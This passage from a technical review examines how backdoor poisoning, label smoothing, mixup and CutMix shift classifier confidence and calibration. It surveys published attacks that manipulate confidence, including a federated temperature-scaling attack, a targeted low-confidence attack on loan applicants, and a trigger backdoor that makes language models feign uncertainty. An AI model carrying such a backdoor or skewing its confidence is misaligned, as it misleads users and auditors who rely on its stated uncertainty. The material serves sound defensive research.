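Smoothing and missed triggers both lower confidence, by exactly the same amount in the first two rows. Underconfidence alone is therefore not enough to tell a poisoned model from a smoothed one. When both are present, their effects nearly add up, but smoothing shrinks the effect of the missed triggers by a tenth because it takes a tenth of the weight away from every label, right or wrong.

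The probabilities of the other classes are more informative. Smoothing takes probability from the correct class and divides it equally, whereas missed triggers give it all to the target class. Smoothing also lowers confidence on clean images of every class, including the target class, deer, while missed triggers in a dirty-label attack don't lower it on deer. Real networks don't divide the probability equally, because a truck looks more like a car than like a frog. Unequal shares are therefore a reason to suspect poison only if a clean network trained with the same smoothing factor doesn't have them.

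A user who receives a finished model may not know whether the developer used label smoothing, or how much. Newer methods for improving calibration raise the same problem. *FedLAS* (2026) cites a mathematical result that many of them implicitly apply label smoothing, with a strength that depends on the network's output for each image. An underconfident model trained with one of these methods could look poisoned to someone who checked only for ordinary smoothing.

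If the network memorises wrong labels instead of averaging them, smoothing can hide the damage completely. If it misses every trigger at a 10% poisoning rate, it labels a tenth of the clean non-target images as deer, so its accuracy is 91%. With smoothing of 0.1, its confidence would also be about 91% on both right and wrong answers, so the calibration gap and the ECE would both be zero.

Grouping the predictions by class would reveal the problem. Of every 1,000 test images, the network would label 190 as deer, but only 100 of them would be deer, so it would be 38 points overconfident on these predictions. All its other predictions would be right, and it would be nine points underconfident on them. These figures assume that the network memorises every wrong label and gives the smoothed confidence to every test image. The face recognition results show that confidence on new images can be much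 lower than that, so the overconfidence and underconfidence are unlikely to cancel exactly, but they could plausibly cancel in part.

Smoothing might also counteract some of the other ways a backdoor could affect clean confidence. Guo, Ross and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal probability, while the ordinary loss doesn't depend on how probability is divided among them. If the backdoor has raised the "deer" logit for all images, ordinary training corrects this on an image of a truck only while the higher logit noticeably reduces the probability of "truck". Smoothed training corrects any difference between the "deer" logit and those of the other wrong classes, however small that reduction is. Guo, Ross and colleagues also found stronger neural collapse with smoothing, whereas the backdoored networks in Gu and colleagues' experiments on traffic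 signs had weaker collapse than clean ones. The two effects might offset each other in a smoothed, backdoored network, but this is a conjecture.

### When the attacker softens the labels

An attacker can also soften the labels of the poisoned samples alone. In an ordinary dirty-label attack, the trigger makes the network almost certain of the target class. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) and *LSP Framework* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) weaken the link between trigger and target class, so that the network still predicts the target class but with less confidence.

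Both papers use the term "label smoothing", which is misleading for clean inputs. A developer who smooths labels changes the target of every training image and lowers confidence on all of them, whereas an attacker who softens labels leaves the targets of clean images unchanged. If the network recognises the trigger, it can learn the softer answer for triggered images and keep its usual confidence on the rest. The argument that calibration on clean inputs doesn't shift therefore applies just as it does to hard poison labels.

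Softening the poisoned labels affects clean inputs only when the network misses triggers, and the effect depends on where the rest of each label's weight goes. If half the weight is on the target class and half on the true class, each missed trigger adds half as much wrong label as usual. At a 10% poisoning rate with all triggers missed, confidence on a clean truck then falls by 5 points instead of 10. If the other half is spread evenly over all the non-target classes, very little of it reaches the true class, and confidence falls by 9.4 points, of which 5 go to "deer" and the rest to the other classes.

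Softer labels could also make the network miss more triggers, because learning the trigger reduces the training loss by less when the label is only partly wrong. The published success rates don't suggest a large effect. In Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments, softening lowered attack success by at most one percentage point in five of six attacks and raised it slightly in the sixth. With softened labels, the failure rate is probably higher than the fraction of triggers missed, because the network can recognise a trigger and still give another class slightly more probability. Even if every failure were a missed trigger, the formula predicts that clean confidence would drop by less than one percentage point for each of the dirty-label attacks they tested.

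Both papers evaluate clean inputs by accuracy only, so their results don't show whether confidence on those inputs changed. Peng and colleagues compared hard and softened poison labels for three kinds of trigger on four image datasets, and clean accuracy differed by less than 0.6 points in all twelve comparisons. Li, Guo and colleagues found differences of 0.1 points or less in five of their six attacks. In the sixth, which used the WaNet trigger on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.2% with hard poison labels and 93.5% with softened ones.

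One of the attacks by Li, Guo and colleagues was originally clean-label. Softening moves part of the correct label's weight to wrong classes, so the attack is no longer strictly clean-label. If the network missed the trigger, it would then become less confident about clean images of the target class, the reverse of what happens in an ordinary dirty-label attack. Nobody appears to have looked for this reversal, which would require measuring confidence separately for each class.

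## Mixup, CutMix and backdoor training

Mixup and CutMix combine pairs of training images and their labels. Like label smoothing, they give the network targets below 100% and so tend to lower its confidence on clean inputs. They can also damage a trigger, so researchers have tried them as defences against backdoors.

### How the two techniques combine images

Mixup takes two random training images $x_i$ and $x_j$, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and trains the network on their weighted average:

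$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j \qquad\quad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution. At $\alpha = 1$, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.1$, most values are close to 0 or 1, so most mixed images closely resemble one of the originals.

CutMix, which Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, introduced, pastes a rectangle from one image into another instead of blending them:

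$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B \qquad\quad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\,y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. It therefore covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image, which equals the weight of the pasted image's label in the mixed label.

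### A poisoned truck after mixing

Suppose an attacker puts a small white patch on a picture of a truck and relabels it "deer". The table shows what the network receives when this picture is paired with a clean picture of a horse.

| Training image | Trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | Intact | 100% deer |
| Mixup, 70% truck | Whole, at 70% strength | 70% deer, 30% horse |
| CutMix, horse rectangle beside the trigger | Intact | 70% deer, 30% horse |
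| CutMix, horse rectangle over the trigger | Gone | 70% deer, 30% horse |
| CutMix, truck rectangle with the trigger, pasted into the horse | Intact | 30% deer, 70% horse |
| CutMix, truck rectangle without the trigger, pasted into the horse | Gone | 30% deer, 70% horse |

Under mixup, the strength of the trigger always equals the share of "deer" in the label, so the network can still learn that the patch means "deer". Under CutMix, the two don't always match. In two of its four cases, the network trains on part of an ordinary truck with a "deer" label and no trigger, which is label noise.

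A rough calculation shows how much noise this creates. Let $s$ be the share of the mixed image that comes from the poisoned truck. A very small trigger at a random position survives with probability $s$, and the "deer" label has weight $s$. If $\alpha = 1$, the share of the "deer" weight that arrives without a trigger is

$$\frac{E[s(1-s)]}{E[s]} = \frac{1/6}{1/2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A third of the poison would therefore act as label noise even for a network that used every trigger it saw. With 10% dirty-label poison, the missed-fraction formula gives a clean truck a 3.6% probability of being a deer. This estimate ignores rectangles that extend past the edge of the image and assumes that the network applies what it learns from partial trucks to whole ones. The noise is concentrated in images that show only a small part of the truck, so a network that treated these separately would be more confident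 about whole trucks.

A clean-label attack creates no such noise, because the label is still right after CutMix removes the patch.

### Mixed labels and confidence on clean inputs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, split the mixed label into a fixed part and random noise that averages to zero. The fixed part is

$$\bar{y} + \bar{\lambda}\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

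where $\bar{y}$ is the average label and $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average weight of the dominant image in each pair. If the classes are balanced, this is label smoothing with a factor of $1 - \bar{\lambda}$. At $\alpha = 1$, $\bar{\lambda}$ is 0.75, and with ten classes the average target for the dominant image's class is 77.5%. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it is about 95%.

Confidence on clean images need not fall that far, because mixup also shrinks the images towards the average image. A clean test image is more distinct than the mixed images the network trained on. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, measured calibration for ResNet-18 networks:

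| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No mixup | 95.12 | 2.3 |
| | Mixup, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 96.16 | 1.9 |
| | Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 96.04 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | No mixup | 78.28 | 4.9 |
| | Mixup, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 79.57 | 3.5 |
| | Mixup, $\alpha = 1$ | 79.54 | 9.1 |

Mild mixing improved calibration, and strong mixing made the networks underconfident. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 1$, an ECE of 10% implies a mean confidence of at least 86%, above the average target of 77.5%.

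Mixup's calibration benefit depends more on mixing the labels than on mixing the images. When Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed the images but gave each result the hard label of the nearer class, the benefit disappeared. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) shows in theoretical models that the benefit is larger when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of samples.

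Wang, Li and colleagues later found that mixup can make a network harder to recalibrate. They compared it with ordinary training on four ResNets, four datasets and three values of $\alpha$. Mixup gave a lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons, but after temperature scaling it was worse in about 82% of them. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 3.3% to 0.65% with ordinary training, and from 12.1% to 0.94% with mixup at $\alpha = 1$. On CIFAR-100, however, mixup at $\alpha = 0.1$ remained better on all four networks.

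They traced the problem to the labels by training four variants of mixup. The two variants with softened labels lowered confidence during training and had much larger errors after temperature scaling than the two with hard labels.

One theoretical result, however, favors a modified form of mixup and may matter for poisoned data. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that temperature scaling works less well the more the classes overlap, whereas a modified mixup loss can still give reasonably good calibration. Missed triggers create this kind of overlap, because similar trucks are labeled "truck" in some images and "deer" in others. Whether mixup would help there is untested.

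Evidence on how CutMix affects calibration on clean inputs is more limited. Yun and colleagues report that CutMix reduces overconfidence, but they tested how well confidence distinguishes CIFAR-100 images from those in other datasets, not whether it matches accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

### Early defence experiments

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested mixup and CutMix against a simple backdoor. They added 4×4 patches to CIFAR-10 images of one target class, left the labels unchanged and trained ResNet-18 networks. They then put the patch on test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the test with 20 runs instead of four.

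| Target class patched | Training | Clean accuracy, 4 runs (%) | Attack success, 4 runs (%) | Clean accuracy, 20 runs (%) | Attack success, 20 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary | 94 | 57 | 94.3 | 45.6 |
| | Mixup | 95 | 42 | 94.4 | 23.9 |
| | CutMix | 95 | 23 | 95.1 | 7.0 |
| 100% | Ordinary | 85 | 100 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| | Mixup | 85 | 100 | 85.3 | 99.8 |
| | CutMix | 94 | 36 | 94.2 | 14.1 |

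The first paper's abstract reports that CutMix raised validation accuracy by 9%. This refers to the rise from 85% to 94% when every image in the target class has a patch, which recovers accuracy lost to the attack rather than improving on a clean network. With 10% of the class patched (1% of the training set), the gain was about one point.

If every deer in the training set has a patch, the network can recognise deer by the patch alone. The target class makes up a tenth of the test set, so a loss of about nine points of accuracy means that the network misclassified almost every unpatched deer. If its mean confidence stayed near 94%, it would have been about nine points overconfident on clean images, and CutMix would have removed most of that overconfidence. Neither paper measured confidence or calibration, so this is an inference.

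Mixup did not help in the 100% case, which is expected if the patch fades in proportion to the label's weight. CutMix often shows the network parts of a deer without the patch, so the network has to learn what deer look like.

*DP-InstaHide* also tested two subtler attacks. One was a hidden-trigger attack, which alters training images so that a patch works better at test time. Mixup reduced its success rate from 60% to 20%, and CutMix reduced it to 10%. The other was a clean-label attack, whose success rate fell from 65% to 25% with mixup and to 15% with CutMix. Each rate comes from 20 trials and is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each trial counted as a single success or failure. If so, mixup and CutMix differ by only two trials on each attack.

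The method that gives *DP-InstaHide* its name averages $k$ images and adds random noise. It comes with a guarantee based on differential privacy, a limit on how much any one training sample can affect the result. The limit $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\epsilon \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

where $T$ is the number of mixed images and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. Smaller values are safer, so mixing more images strengthens the guarantee. It applies to any bounded cost that an attacker wants to reduce, so in principle it also covers changes in confidence. However, the guaranteed minimum cost shrinks by a factor of $e^{-l\epsilon}$ when the attacker alters $l$ images. With 500 altered images and $\epsilon = 1$, this factor is $e^{-500}$, and the guarantee is worthless in practice.

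The paper tested mixup with noise only against a targeted attack that uses no trigger and makes the network misclassify one chosen image. In the earlier paper's test of the same attack, mixing four images at a time without noise cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, or to 55% when the attacker had prepared for the defence. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.5%. If all four images have equal weight, no class gets more than a quarter of the label unless two images share a class. Such strong mixing could make a network severely underconfident, but the paper reports only accuracy and attack success.

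### Tests against other backdoors

CutMix did less well in a newer test with dirty labels. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared their own defence with CutMix on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. They used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. CutMix lowered average attack success from 92.6% to 80.6% and clean accuracy from 98.5% to 97.7%.

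The last two columns below give predicted, not measured, falls in mean confidence. The predictions come from the missed-fraction formula and assume that every failed attack is a missed trigger and that the network trained on the poisoned data with CutMix. They leave out the effect of the mixed labels.

| Attack | Success without CutMix (%) | Success with CutMix (%) | Predicted fall without CutMix (points) | Predicted fall with CutMix (points) |
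|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.3 | 87.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| WaNet | 84.7 | 70.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| BATT | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PhysicalBA | 89.4 | 64.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

CutMix probably had no effect on BATT because any piece it cuts out of a rotated image is still rotated. Li, Arora and colleagues evaluated the networks by clean accuracy and attack success and did not measure calibration.

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) includes mixup in a backdoor defence for semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Two other measures, including blurring the images, cut attack success from 90% to 1% but also reduced clean accuracy. The defence then mixes labelled images with unlabelled ones that the network classifies with high confidence. This spreads any remaining triggers across all classes and is meant to recover some of the lost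 accuracy.

Researchers have also tried manifold mixup, which blends the network's internal features instead of the pixels, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. They tested both methods on ResNet-50 and two other architectures with several triggers, and the results varied by architecture and trigger.

Logit squeezing and manifold mixup could both change confidence a great deal without any poison. Logit squeezing limits how far the top logit can exceed the others. Thulasidasan and colleagues measured an ECE of 22% on CIFAR-100 after 200 epochs with manifold mixup, compared with 4.7% for ordinary mixup on the same type of network. After 2,000 epochs, ECE with manifold mixup was 6%.

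### When the defence turns poison into label noise

These results suggest a side effect that nobody appears to have tested. If mixing stops a network from learning the trigger but the poisoned samples stay in the training set, their wrong labels become label noise. Mixing that works well against a dirty-label attack should then lower confidence on clean inputs more than mixing does when the training data is clean. The original experiments by Borgnia and colleagues could not have shown this, because their poisoned images kept their true labels.

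Mixing could have a large effect on mean confidence. At a 10% poisoning rate, a backdoor that succeeds 98% of the time should lower mean confidence by only 0.2 points. If mixing made the network miss every trigger, the drop would be 9 points with hard labels. With mixup at $\alpha = 0.1$, it would be about 8.5 points, because the mixed labels slightly reduce the effect. The mixing itself would lower confidence by another 5 points in a network that reproduced its targets exactly.

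Two findings make the prediction more plausible. First, mixup appears to limit memorising, which would make the network overconfident instead. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks for 1,000 passes through the data and found that the training loss approached zero without mixup but stayed well above zero with it. A network that rarely sees the same mixed image twice has less chance to memorise a wrong label, so it should average the conflicting labels. Second, mixup's underconfidence can add to underconfidence from other sources. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports this for mixup combined with ensembles.

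The prediction could still be wrong, because an attack can fail even when the network detects the trigger. CutMix training often pairs an intact trigger with a label that is only 30% deer. At test time, the network may detect the trigger but give "truck" slightly more probability than "deer". The attack then fails, but the network still treats poisoned images separately, and its confidence on clean trucks need not fall.

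Four sets of networks would be enough for a test: clean and poisoned training data, each with and without mixing. The attack should be dirty-label, and the quantity to compare is

$$D = \bigl(\text{gap}_{\text{poisoned, mixed}} - \text{gap}_{\text{clean, mixed}}\bigr) - \bigl(\text{gap}_{\text{poisoned, plain}} - \text{gap}_{\text{clean, plain}}\bigr)$$

where each gap is the average calibration gap of one set before temperature scaling. A negative $D$ would mean that poison lowers confidence relative to accuracy more when the network trains on mixed images. Comparing only the two poisoned sets would not be enough, because mixing lowers confidence on clean data too. ECE would not be a safe substitute for the gap, since it can hide a change from overconfidence to underconfidence.

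If the gap varies by about 0.3 points between networks, as assumed earlier, the standard error of $D$ with $m$ networks in each set is $0.6/\sqrt{m}$. Detecting a one-point effect, about the size predicted for PhysicalBA, would take three networks in each of the four sets, or twelve in total. Detecting a half-point effect would take 48 in total.

Two additions would help identify the cause. The first is to mix the images but keep the hard label of the nearer class. This would damage the triggers without softening the labels, so any extra fall in confidence on poisoned data would probably come from missed triggers. The second is to break the gaps down by class, because mixing lowers confidence on clean deer and missed triggers should not.

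## Training attacks that target calibration directly

The attackers described so far want wrong predictions, and any change in confidence on clean inputs is a side effect. Other attackers tamper with training to change confidence while trying to preserve accuracy. Their results show how far confidence can move without a visible loss of accuracy, but they aren't evidence of how an ordinary backdoor affects confidence, because these attackers choose the direction of the shift and train for it.

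### The Temperature Scaling Attack

In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or people's phones, train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the results into a new shared model.

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning*, describe an attack by malicious clients who leave their data and labels intact and use no trigger. What they change is the way they train, mainly the softmax temperature $\tau$, a number by which they divide the logits:

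$$p_k^{(\tau)}(x) = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it makes them more extreme. Temperature scaling divides the logits by $\tau$ after training, and the deployed model keeps the division. In the attack, malicious clients divide the logits by $\tau$ during training, but the deployed model omits the division.

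### Why the mismatch shifts confidence

Suppose first that every client trains at the same temperature. Training fits the scaled probabilities to the labels, so the logits have to offset the division by the temperature $\tau$. If 67% of images like a given one are trucks, 24% are cars and 9% are buses, an ideal network learns logits of 2, 1 and 0 at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 2$ it needs logits twice as large to reach the same probabilities in training.

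| Training temperature | Logits the network learns | Confidence during training (%) | Confidence after deployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 67 | 51 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 67 | 87 |

All three networks predict "truck" and are right 67% of the time. After deployment, the first is 16 points underconfident and the last is 20 points overconfident.

The same thing happens at each training step. With two classes, a lead of 3 for the correct logit means 95% confidence at the ordinary temperature. At $\tau = 5$, the training loss uses a confidence of only 65%, so training continues to widen a lead that is already large. A lead of 1 means 73% confidence at the ordinary temperature but 99% at $\tau = 0.2$, so training almost stops while the deployed model's confidence would still be low.

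Honest clients train at $\tau = 1$ and pull the logits back. A rough limit on the attack follows if malicious clients make up a share $m$ of the clients, all clients pull equally hard and the network reproduces label frequencies. Training then settles where

$$(1-m)\,\bar{c} + m\,\bar{c}_\tau = A \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \bar{c} - A = \frac{m}{1-m}\,\bigl(A - \bar{c}_\tau\bigr)$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $\bar{c}$ is the deployed model's mean confidence and $\bar{c}_\tau$ is the same network's mean confidence at the attackers' temperature. Since neither $\bar{c}$ nor $\bar{c}_\tau$ can exceed 100%, the calibration gap must lie between $-\frac{m}{1-m}(1-A)$ and $1-A$. The attack therefore has more room to cause overconfidence than underconfidence, and less room in both directions when the classifier is accurate. Lee and colleagues do not give this limit, which is derived here.

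### Results on three image collections

In the main experiments, 13 of 50 clients were malicious. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked five clients at random, and each took five training steps. The mix of classes differed from client to client. Lee and colleagues averaged results over five random seeds. They computed the signed error as accuracy minus confidence, so the gaps below have the opposite sign from theirs. A temperature of 1 means no attack.

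| Data and network | Attackers' temperature | Accuracy (%) | Calibration gap (points) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small network | 0.2 | 91.4 | −5.3 | 5.3 |
| | 0.5 | 91.5 | −4.8 | 4.8 |
| | 1 | 91.6 | −3.1 | 3.1 |
| | 2 | 91.5 | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| | 5 | 91.1 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.2 | 68.3 | −7.7 | 7.7 |
| | 0.5 | 68.6 | −3.8 | 3.9 |
| | 1 | 68.6 | +0.8 | 1.6 |
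| | 2 | 68.6 | +6.0 | 6.0 |
| | 5 | 67.6 | +13.4 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 35.4 | +2.9 | 11.6 |
| | 0.5 | 35.7 | +10.4 | 10.4 |
| | 1 | 36.2 | +15.6 | 15.6 |
| | 2 | 37.2 | +24.2 | 24.2 |
| | 5 | 37.6 | +38.2 | 38.2 |

On CIFAR-10, mean confidence rose from 69% to 81% at temperature 5 and fell to about 61% at temperature 0.2. Accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 68.6%, a range that could come from the random seeds. Seeds are unlikely to explain the confidence shifts of about 12 and 8 points, because the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 3.1 points at temperature 5 and 4.3 at 0.2. On CIFAR-100 at temperature 5, the classifier had a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 38%.

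The underconfidence results stay within the derived limit. With 26% malicious clients, the gap should fall by at most 3 points on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. The measured falls at temperature 0.2 were 2.2 and 8.6 points.

The effect grew with the share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the calibration gap already differed from the clean model's when 10% of clients were malicious. At 40%, it reached about 18 to 19 points in either direction, while accuracy stayed nearly flat. Attackers can't raise the temperature indefinitely, since accuracy started to drop noticeably at a temperature of about 10. This is probably because the scaled probabilities are then so nearly equal that training barely distinguishes the classes.

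These classifiers were much less accurate than the centrally trained networks in earlier sections, which reached about 95% on CIFAR-10. At 95% accuracy, the same share of attackers could make a classifier at most 5 points overconfident or, by the derived limit, about 2 points underconfident. The large shifts in the table therefore depend partly on the classifiers' error rates.

### When an attack lowers ECE

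ECE fell in some of the attacked runs. On MNIST, it was 3.11% for the clean model and 0.85% when the attackers trained at temperature 2. The clean model was 3.1 points underconfident, and the attack raised mean confidence from 88.5% to 92.0%, which was 0.6 points above accuracy. Accuracy, the Brier score and NLL barely changed, so a check based on all four measures would have found either no change or an improvement. At temperature 3, the model was 2.7 points overconfident, but its ECE of 2.78% was still lower than the clean model's.

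On CIFAR-100, the clean model was 15.6 points overconfident, so an attack meant to lower confidence improved its calibration. ECE fell to 7.9% at temperature 0.25. At 0.2, ECE was 11.6% and the average gap was +2.9 points with a standard deviation of 13.9, so the attack must have left some of the five models overconfident and others underconfident.

Khan and Misri's label-noise experiment had a milder form of the same problem, because the gap changed sign and ECE barely moved. Comparing the signed gap with a clean model's avoids this problem. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the accuracy curves for different temperatures almost coincided over 100 rounds, while the gaps separated. However, a server needs labelled data that represent all clients to monitor the gap, and it may not have any. Lee and colleagues also tested three methods of combining updates that are meant to limit the influence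 of malicious clients. None reliably prevented the shift, and two cut accuracy to below about 50%.

### Confidence as a switch

Lee and colleagues also simulated a medical triage system, using a classifier that detects irregular heartbeats in recordings from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database. Federated clients, a quarter of them malicious, trained the classifier for 20 rounds. (The paper lists 10 clients in one place and 20 in another.) The system sends predictions with confidence below a threshold to a clinician. The outcome is bad if a wrong prediction skips this check or a correct one takes up the clinician's time.

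In the model without an attack, 250 wrong predictions skipped the check at a threshold of 0.9. When the attackers trained at temperature 5, the number rose to 1,812. When they trained at temperature 0.2, unnecessary checks rose from 1,647 to 8,465. The abstract calls the wrong predictions that skipped the check "missed critical cases", but they could also include normal heartbeats that the classifier labelled abnormal.

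The overconfidence attack should also reduce unnecessary checks, since fewer correct predictions fall below the threshold. A hospital that tracked only its clinicians' workload could mistake the attack's effect for an improvement.

The effect depends on how a system uses the probabilities. Lee and colleagues also attacked DETR, an object-detection network, on street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. DETR makes 100 guesses per image and discards those with a high probability of "no object". Training at temperature 5 made that probability too high, so DETR returned almost no objects, while training at 0.2 made it return far too many. In a third test, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 at temperature 0.5. The flatter probabilities made unlikely words more likely to be selected, and the printed example is repetitive and partly garbled.

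This attack requires control over a client's training procedure, which an attacker who can only alter data lacks. Lee and colleagues leave open whether altering samples or labels alone could produce similar shifts.

### Low confidence for a chosen group

Someone who controls all of training can also lower a model's confidence on one group of inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who wants to turn away certain applicants without rejecting them. The paper's attack, Mirage, lowers the model's confidence on these applicants, so the system sends them to slow manual review. The model still predicts the right answer for them, so an accuracy check doesn't reveal the attack.

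Mirage fine-tunes a finished model. Inputs outside the chosen group keep their usual labels, and inputs inside it get heavily smoothed ones.

In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues lowered a ResNet-18's confidence on willows, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100 images. The model sorts the images into 20 broad classes, such as trees. With a smoothing factor of 0.85, the target for a willow was 19% for "tree" and 4% for each other class. After the attack, accuracy went from 92.0% to 92.2% on willows and from 83.98% to 83.92% overall. ECE rose from 6.6% to 18.2%.

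The willow images alone can't explain that rise, because changing the confidence of 1% of the images can move ECE by at most two points, one for the bins they leave and one for the bins they enter. If Rabanser and colleagues computed ECE on the ordinary test set, confidence must also have changed on other images, which the attack was not supposed to affect. Fine-tuning could have caused this, since it came after temperature scaling and may have undone that correction. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the attacker also shifted calibration on ordinary inputs without intending to.

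The results on a dataset of loan applications fit the intended effect better. The chosen group, 2.2% of the data, was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. After the attack, ECE rose from 0.9% to 2.9%, while accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8%.

Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor measure the calibration error in each confidence bin on a reference dataset. The Mirage attack pushes accurate predictions into a low-confidence bin, which raises that bin's calibration error. The audit becomes unreliable if the reference data contain too few people from the targeted group. A large error also isn't proof of tampering, because models can be miscalibrated for other reasons.

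### A backdoor that changes only uncertainty

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor meant to make a language model unsure of its answer only when the prompt contains a trigger. They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 six-option multiple-choice questions, and half of the training data contained a trigger. For questions with the trigger, the training loss pulled the option probabilities towards equality, with the original answer slightly ahead. For clean questions, the labels were the model's own earlier answers.

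The experiments used three triggers: a short inserted string, a small change to the wording before the answer, and a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean style. An attack counted as successful on a question if the trigger increased the model's uncertainty. The measures of uncertainty were entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely, and the size of a conformal prediction set, a list of options that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The success rate is the lower of the results from these two measures. The table shows the results for the inserted string.

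| Model | Accuracy, clean prompts (%) | Accuracy, with trigger (%) | Attack success (%) | Attack success, biomedical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 62.6 | 64.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.0 | 53.2 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 63.4 | 100 | 57.2 |
| Yi-34B | 73.8 | 76.8 | 97.2 | 93.5 |

The other two triggers succeeded on every question in the first three models and on 94–96% in Yi-34B. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions did not remove the backdoor from Mistral-7B, where attack success stayed at 100%.

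These success rates do not measure how much confidence fell, because any increase in uncertainty counts as a success, however small. By the entropy measure alone, a trigger that changed the probabilities at random would succeed on about half the questions. The attack also sometimes changed the models' answers. Mistral-7B lost 11 points of accuracy when the prompt contained the trigger, and Qwen2-7B lost 7.

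Zeng and colleagues report only accuracy for clean prompts, which they describe as very close to that of the original models. They give no ECE or calibration gap, so their results do not show whether the backdoor changed confidence on clean prompts.

Fine-tuning may have made the models more confident on clean prompts without making them more accurate. The clean half of the training data used the model's own answers as hard labels, including its wrong ones, and training on such labels raises the probability of whatever the model already answers. In the extreme case, where mean confidence on clean prompts approached 100%, Llama3-8B would be about 37 points overconfident. The size of any real shift is unknown, but it could be measured by comparing the models' probabilities on clean prompts before and after fine-tuning.

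### Attacks on individual inputs

An attacker who can only add training data may still be able to manipulate a model's confidence locally. In *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) used correctly labelled poison to create a region of false high confidence around one chosen out-of-domain input, which the model would otherwise have rejected for low confidence. Overall performance did not suffer. An ordinary clean test set would probably not reveal this attack, because it contains no inputs from that region.

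Test-time attacks, by contrast, alter a model's inputs but not the model, so they do not affect calibration on clean inputs. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, made small changes to CIFAR-100 images that raised a ResNet's ECE from 5.2% to 60.6% without changing any predicted class. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered images given to models that answer questions about them. The answers stayed the same, but the ranking by confidence was mostly reversed, so that wrong answers scored higher than right ones.

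Tampering with a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before each user's question, falls between attacks on training and attacks on individual inputs. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes trigger words that lower the confidence a model states in its answers. An attacker who hides them in the system prompt affects every later question, including ordinary ones, without tampering with the model's training.

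## Whether recalibration hides or exposes poisoning

Developers often recalibrate a classifier before they release it. They use held-out labelled data to adjust how its logits turn into probabilities, without changing the trained network. If poisoning has shifted confidence on clean inputs, recalibration may remove the shift and leave the backdoor in place. Nobody appears to have measured this for a trigger backdoor. The evidence consists of arithmetic, tests with other attacks and experiments with wrong labels.

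### How developers fit the temperature

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number, $T$. To choose it, a developer runs the finished network on $n$ held-out images and looks for the value that gives their labels the highest probability overall, which is the same as the lowest negative log-likelihood:

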